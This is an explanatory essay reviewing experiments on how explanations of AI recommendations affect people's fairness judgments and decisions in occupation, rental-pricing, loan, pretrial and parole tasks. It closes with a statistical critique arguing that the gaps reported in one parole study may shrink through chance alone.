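The clearest evidence on how fairness ratings relate to decisions comes from a study about occupations, not credit or crime. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. Eight recommendations were correct, and the other six followed gender stereotypes, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

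One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw highlighted words, which work much like the bars in a chart. The colour showed whether a word pointed towards "professor" or "teacher", and a stronger colour meant a larger effect. For one of these two groups, the highlighting came from a model that used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". For the other, it came from a model that used words associated with gender, including "husband" and "wife" and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers picked biographies on which both models agreed, so all three groups received the same recommendations.

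| | No highlighting | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness (1–5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men in how often participants mistook professors for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

Highlighting gendered words instead of job-related ones lowered perceived fairness by about 1.1 standard deviations. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest.

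But people who thought the AI was unfair were no better at recognizing its mistakes. They overrode more of both its wrong and its right recommendations, in about the same ratio as everyone else. The small differences in accuracy between the three groups were not statistically significant.

Overriding the AI indiscriminately can still halve the gap between women and men in how many professors are mistaken for teachers. Suppose someone overrides two of the AI's "teacher" recommendations for women, one for an actual teacher and one for a professor. This corrects one mistake and creates another, so the total stays the same, but the number of women professors mistaken for teachers falls from three to two.

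Whether the decisions became fairer depends on how fairness is defined. People whose explanations showed gendered words made decisions with more equal error rates for women and men, which is a common statistical definition of fairness, but they did not become more likely to judge a particular woman correctly. Explanations that showed job-related words made the AI look fairer, but participants who saw them treated women and men less equally than participants who saw no explanation.

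Overriding at random also reduced accuracy only slightly in this study because the AI was wrong so often. If a lender's model made 100 predictions and 90 were right, someone who overrode 20 of them at random would on average correct two mistakes and create 18. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 74%, even if the gap between groups became smaller.

### Biased advice about rental prices

Explanations can also lead people to follow a biased model more closely. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin asked people to act as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in New York City. This study also wasn't about credit or crime, but its explanations used SHAP. The page for each rental listed 21 features, including the host's race. Features had a red background if they raised the price the AI predicted the host would accept and a blue one if they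 lowered it, with darker colours for larger effects.

The researchers trained one model with a strong racial bias and another with very little. For the biased model, the colours consistently showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price by a relatively large amount. Some participants saw a model's predictions with the colours, others saw only the predictions, and a control group had no AI. The analysis covers 459 people.

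Participants who used the more biased model made more biased bids. The median difference between their bids to Black and white hosts was 8.2% of the client's budget, compared with 0.4% for participants who used the less biased model. On a $200 budget, that is about $16 compared with $1.

Explanations also widened the racial difference in bids. Two of the ten rentals were nearly identical except for the host's race. Without explanations, the median participant bid the same for both. With explanations, the median bid to the Black host was lower by 3.6% of the budget, or about $7 of a $200 budget (p = 0.032). Across all ten rentals, the median difference rose from 1.1% to 2.3% (p = 0.025). These figures combine the two models, so they don't show how much explanations changed bids with the biased model alone.

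Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations led people to justify the bias as a real pattern in the data. Black hosts in the records did charge less than white hosts even for similar rentals, an average of $135 compared with $162. Participants also had a reason to use this pattern, because they kept half of whatever they saved the client, as long as the host would have accepted the bid. The actual sums were tiny, with a $40 saving earning a participant about ten cents, but the incentive favoured bidding low wherever a host might accept it. A loan officer whose pay depended on avoiding defaults would have a similar reason to follow a biased prediction.

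The researchers did not ask participants whether the model was fair. Some may have overlooked the bias, while others may have noticed it, disliked it and followed the prediction anyway. The loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests the second reaction is possible, because bars that exposed a gender bias also led people to judge fewer women likely to repay.

The effect seems to have ended when the AI was removed. Everyone then bid on ten more rentals without it, and the racial differences in their bids did not vary significantly between the groups. Participants had used the model for only ten bids and received no feedback on them, so this is weak evidence about a bank employee who uses the same model for years.

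### Reasons beside loan and pretrial scores

Two experiments with loan or criminal-risk predictions looked at how people use a score when they also see the reasons for it. Both presented the reasons as lists of features, without bars.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen had 732 people estimate the risk that borrowers would default and 1,156 people estimate the risk that defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. Each person judged 40 cases. Some saw the model's prediction alone, while others also saw which features had noticeably raised or lowered it. Seeing the features did not make estimates significantly more accurate in either setting.

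The explanations had mixed effects on how much people relied on the model. In the loan task, people who saw explanations gave more weight to the model's better predictions, while people who saw only the prediction did not. In the pretrial task, both groups gave less weight to the better predictions. So an explanation that helps people use one model well may not help with another.

The explanations did not remove racial bias from the pretrial estimates either. In every version of the task, participants on average estimated a higher risk than the model did for Black defendants and a lower risk for white defendants. When participants saw the prediction alone, their adjustments for the two groups differed by 2.3 percentage points. Having people write down their own estimate before they saw the model's reduced this difference the most, to 0.6 points. Green and Chen could not repeat this analysis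 for loans because the records did not include borrowers' race or sex.

The COMPAS experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows more directly that people's opinions of a model's fairness can change without changing their decisions. People who saw the full SHAP list rated the model less fair when its racial gap in false positives was larger, but neither they nor any other group gave its scores less weight. All five groups that saw a score followed it more closely when it was more accurate for the defendants they judged.

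None of the explanations significantly reduced the racial gap in participants' own false positives, compared with an unexplained score. But participants did try to compensate for racial bias by lowering the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white defendants, the opposite of what Green and Chen had found. On the eleven-point scale, this difference was 0.15 points with an unexplained score and reached its largest value, 0.59 points, with the varied counterfactuals.

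Ibrahim and colleagues think that people had become more aware of racial bias in algorithms. If so, participants were partly acting on a general suspicion they already had, and a blanket adjustment based on that suspicion applies equally to defendants whose scores are too high and those whose scores are right.

### Bars that show bias

The parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* tested a chart that is meant to show unfairness itself, not just what influenced a prediction. Each bar represents a feature's contribution to the model's racial bias, and a dashed line marks the total bias. The researchers propose calculating the bars with a variant of permutation importance, the shuffling method behind the home-loan rankings:

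bar = the model's racial gap − the average gap after shuffling the feature

The researchers chose to measure the gap between groups in how often a prediction of reoffending is correct. If the gap is 20 points and falls to 5 when they shuffle the number of prior crimes, the bar for prior crimes would be 15 points long. A chart like this could reveal that a feature acts as a proxy for race, which people often fail to notice in an ordinary importance chart.

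The experiment did not use a real model. The researchers generated the bars with random numbers, showed high and low bias equally often, and made half of the AI's recommendations correct. This gave them control over what participants saw, but the bars contained no useful information, because a recommendation shown with high bias was no more likely to be wrong than one shown with low bias.

The 48 participants, all from the United States, included equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from COMPAS records. The researchers copied each criminal history into profiles of different races and sexes, then added new names, ages and photographs. Every group of candidates therefore had the same criminal histories and rate of reoffending.

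Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with both recommendations and bias bars. The order of the three conditions varied. Eight profiles covered every combination of sex, race and later reoffending. The number doubled to 16 because the AI could recommend either decision, and to 32 because its bias could be high or low.

| | Alone | AI recommendation | Recommendation and bias bars |
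|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Parole denials that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap between male and female candidates | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score (0–100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

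A decision counted as correct if the participant denied parole to someone who later reoffended or granted it to someone who did not. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The bars did not significantly reduce agreement with the AI (p = 0.305), and they made the system significantly harder to use. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown in the charts 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. The researchers consider this a high degree of understanding, but participants still often misread the main message of the chart.

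The main result is that the gaps between groups shrank. The researchers measured each person's gap as an absolute value, so it counted as positive whichever group the person judged more accurately. Both accuracy gaps fell by more than half between the first condition and the third. The gaps in the share of candidates denied parole, in false positives and in false negatives also shrank. After correcting for multiple tests, the researchers found significant differences between the conditions on most of these measures.

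Two details suggest that the bars may not have caused the improvement. The bars showed only racial bias, yet the gap between male and female candidates fell about as much as the gap between Black and white candidates. The gaps had already fallen considerably when people saw recommendations without bars.

### How chance shrinks the gaps

A simpler explanation is that the later columns of the table cover more decisions. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large the gaps would be if nobody treated the groups differently.

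Imagine a participant who is right 60% of the time about men and 60% of the time about women. In the first condition, this person judges four men and four women. By luck, they might be right about three of the men and only two of the women, which gives a gap of 25 points. Treating each decision as an independent event with a 60% chance of success gives these probabilities:

| Gap | 0 points | 25 points | 50 points | 75 points | 100 points |
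|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 28.0% | 44.2% | 21.3% | 5.8% | 0.7% |

average gap = 0.442 × 25 + 0.213 × 50 + 0.058 × 75 + 0.007 × 100 ≈ 27 points

A perfectly even-handed participant would therefore appear biased 72% of the time, with an average gap of 27 points. The same participant's average gap would fall to 19 points with eight men and eight women, and to 14 with sixteen of each, because luck tends to even out over more decisions.

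The same check works for the other measures. Only candidates who did not reoffend can be false positives, and the first condition had just two such men and two such women, so chance produces even larger gaps. Each cell of the next table gives the gaps in percentage points for 8, 16 and 32 decisions if participants were right about 60% of the people who reoffended and 60% of those who did not, whatever their race or sex.

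| Measure | Chance alone | Observed, sex | Observed, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27, 19, 14 | 24.5, 17.2, 11.0 | 26.6, 16.7, 11.1 |
| Share denied parole | 27, 19, 14 | 22.9, 18.8, 11.7 | 27.1, 18.8, 14.4 |
| False positive rate | 36, 27, 19 | 29.2, 22.9, 12.9 | 39.6, 19.8, 17.0 |
| False negative rate | 36, 27, 19 | 36.6, 27.1, 18.2 | 34.4, 26.0, 19.8 |

Most of the observed gaps are about as large as would be expected from chance, or smaller. The increase from 8 to 32 decisions is enough to explain the apparent improvement, even if people did not change how they treated the candidates.

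There may still have been some real bias, and the bars may have reduced it. Chance gaps tend to be a little smaller than calculated, because real participants differ in accuracy and some candidates are easier to judge than others. But the published comparison can't separate an effect of the bars from the effect of making more decisions.

The problem is a general one. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of the differences between groups are too high on average, especially when the groups are small. Their paper concerns the performance of models, but the same reasoning applies to people's decisions. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

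average measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Even if the true variance is zero, the measured variance is usually positive. When Lum and colleagues corrected for this in census income data, differences that had seemed statistically significant were no longer significant.

The parole researchers considered the unequal numbers of decisions. They report that they simulated the design with synthetic data before the study and found no significant effect of the added variability. They give no figures and don't specify which outcome they tested. If they simulated overall accuracy, for example, they would have been right to find no effect, because making more decisions doesn't change a person's expected accuracy, but it does lower the expected absolute gap. Varying the order of the conditions doesn't solve this, because everyone still made four times as many decisions with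 the bars as they did alone.

The researchers had a good reason to use absolute gaps: if half of the participants favoured Black candidates and half favoured white ones, the signed gaps could average zero even though everyone was biased. But absolute gaps are only comparable between conditions if people make the same number of decisions in each.

The calculation above applies to gaps between groups, so it doesn't explain why the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45.3% to 62.8%. The 45.3% is also hard to reconcile with an overall accuracy of 60.2%. Half of the candidates in each condition later reoffended, so anyone who made more correct than incorrect decisions must also have been right about more than half of the people they denied parole. The researchers may have counted the percentage as zero for participants who denied nobody parole, although it is undefined in those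 cases. That would make the average too low, probably most of all when participants made only eight decisions. The researchers don't explain how they handled this.

The researchers could run a fairer test with the existing data. For each participant, they could draw eight of the 32 decisions made with the bars, one for each combination of sex, race and later reoffending, and calculate the gaps from those eight. They could then average the gaps over many different draws and compare the result directly with the gaps in the eight decisions the same person made without help.
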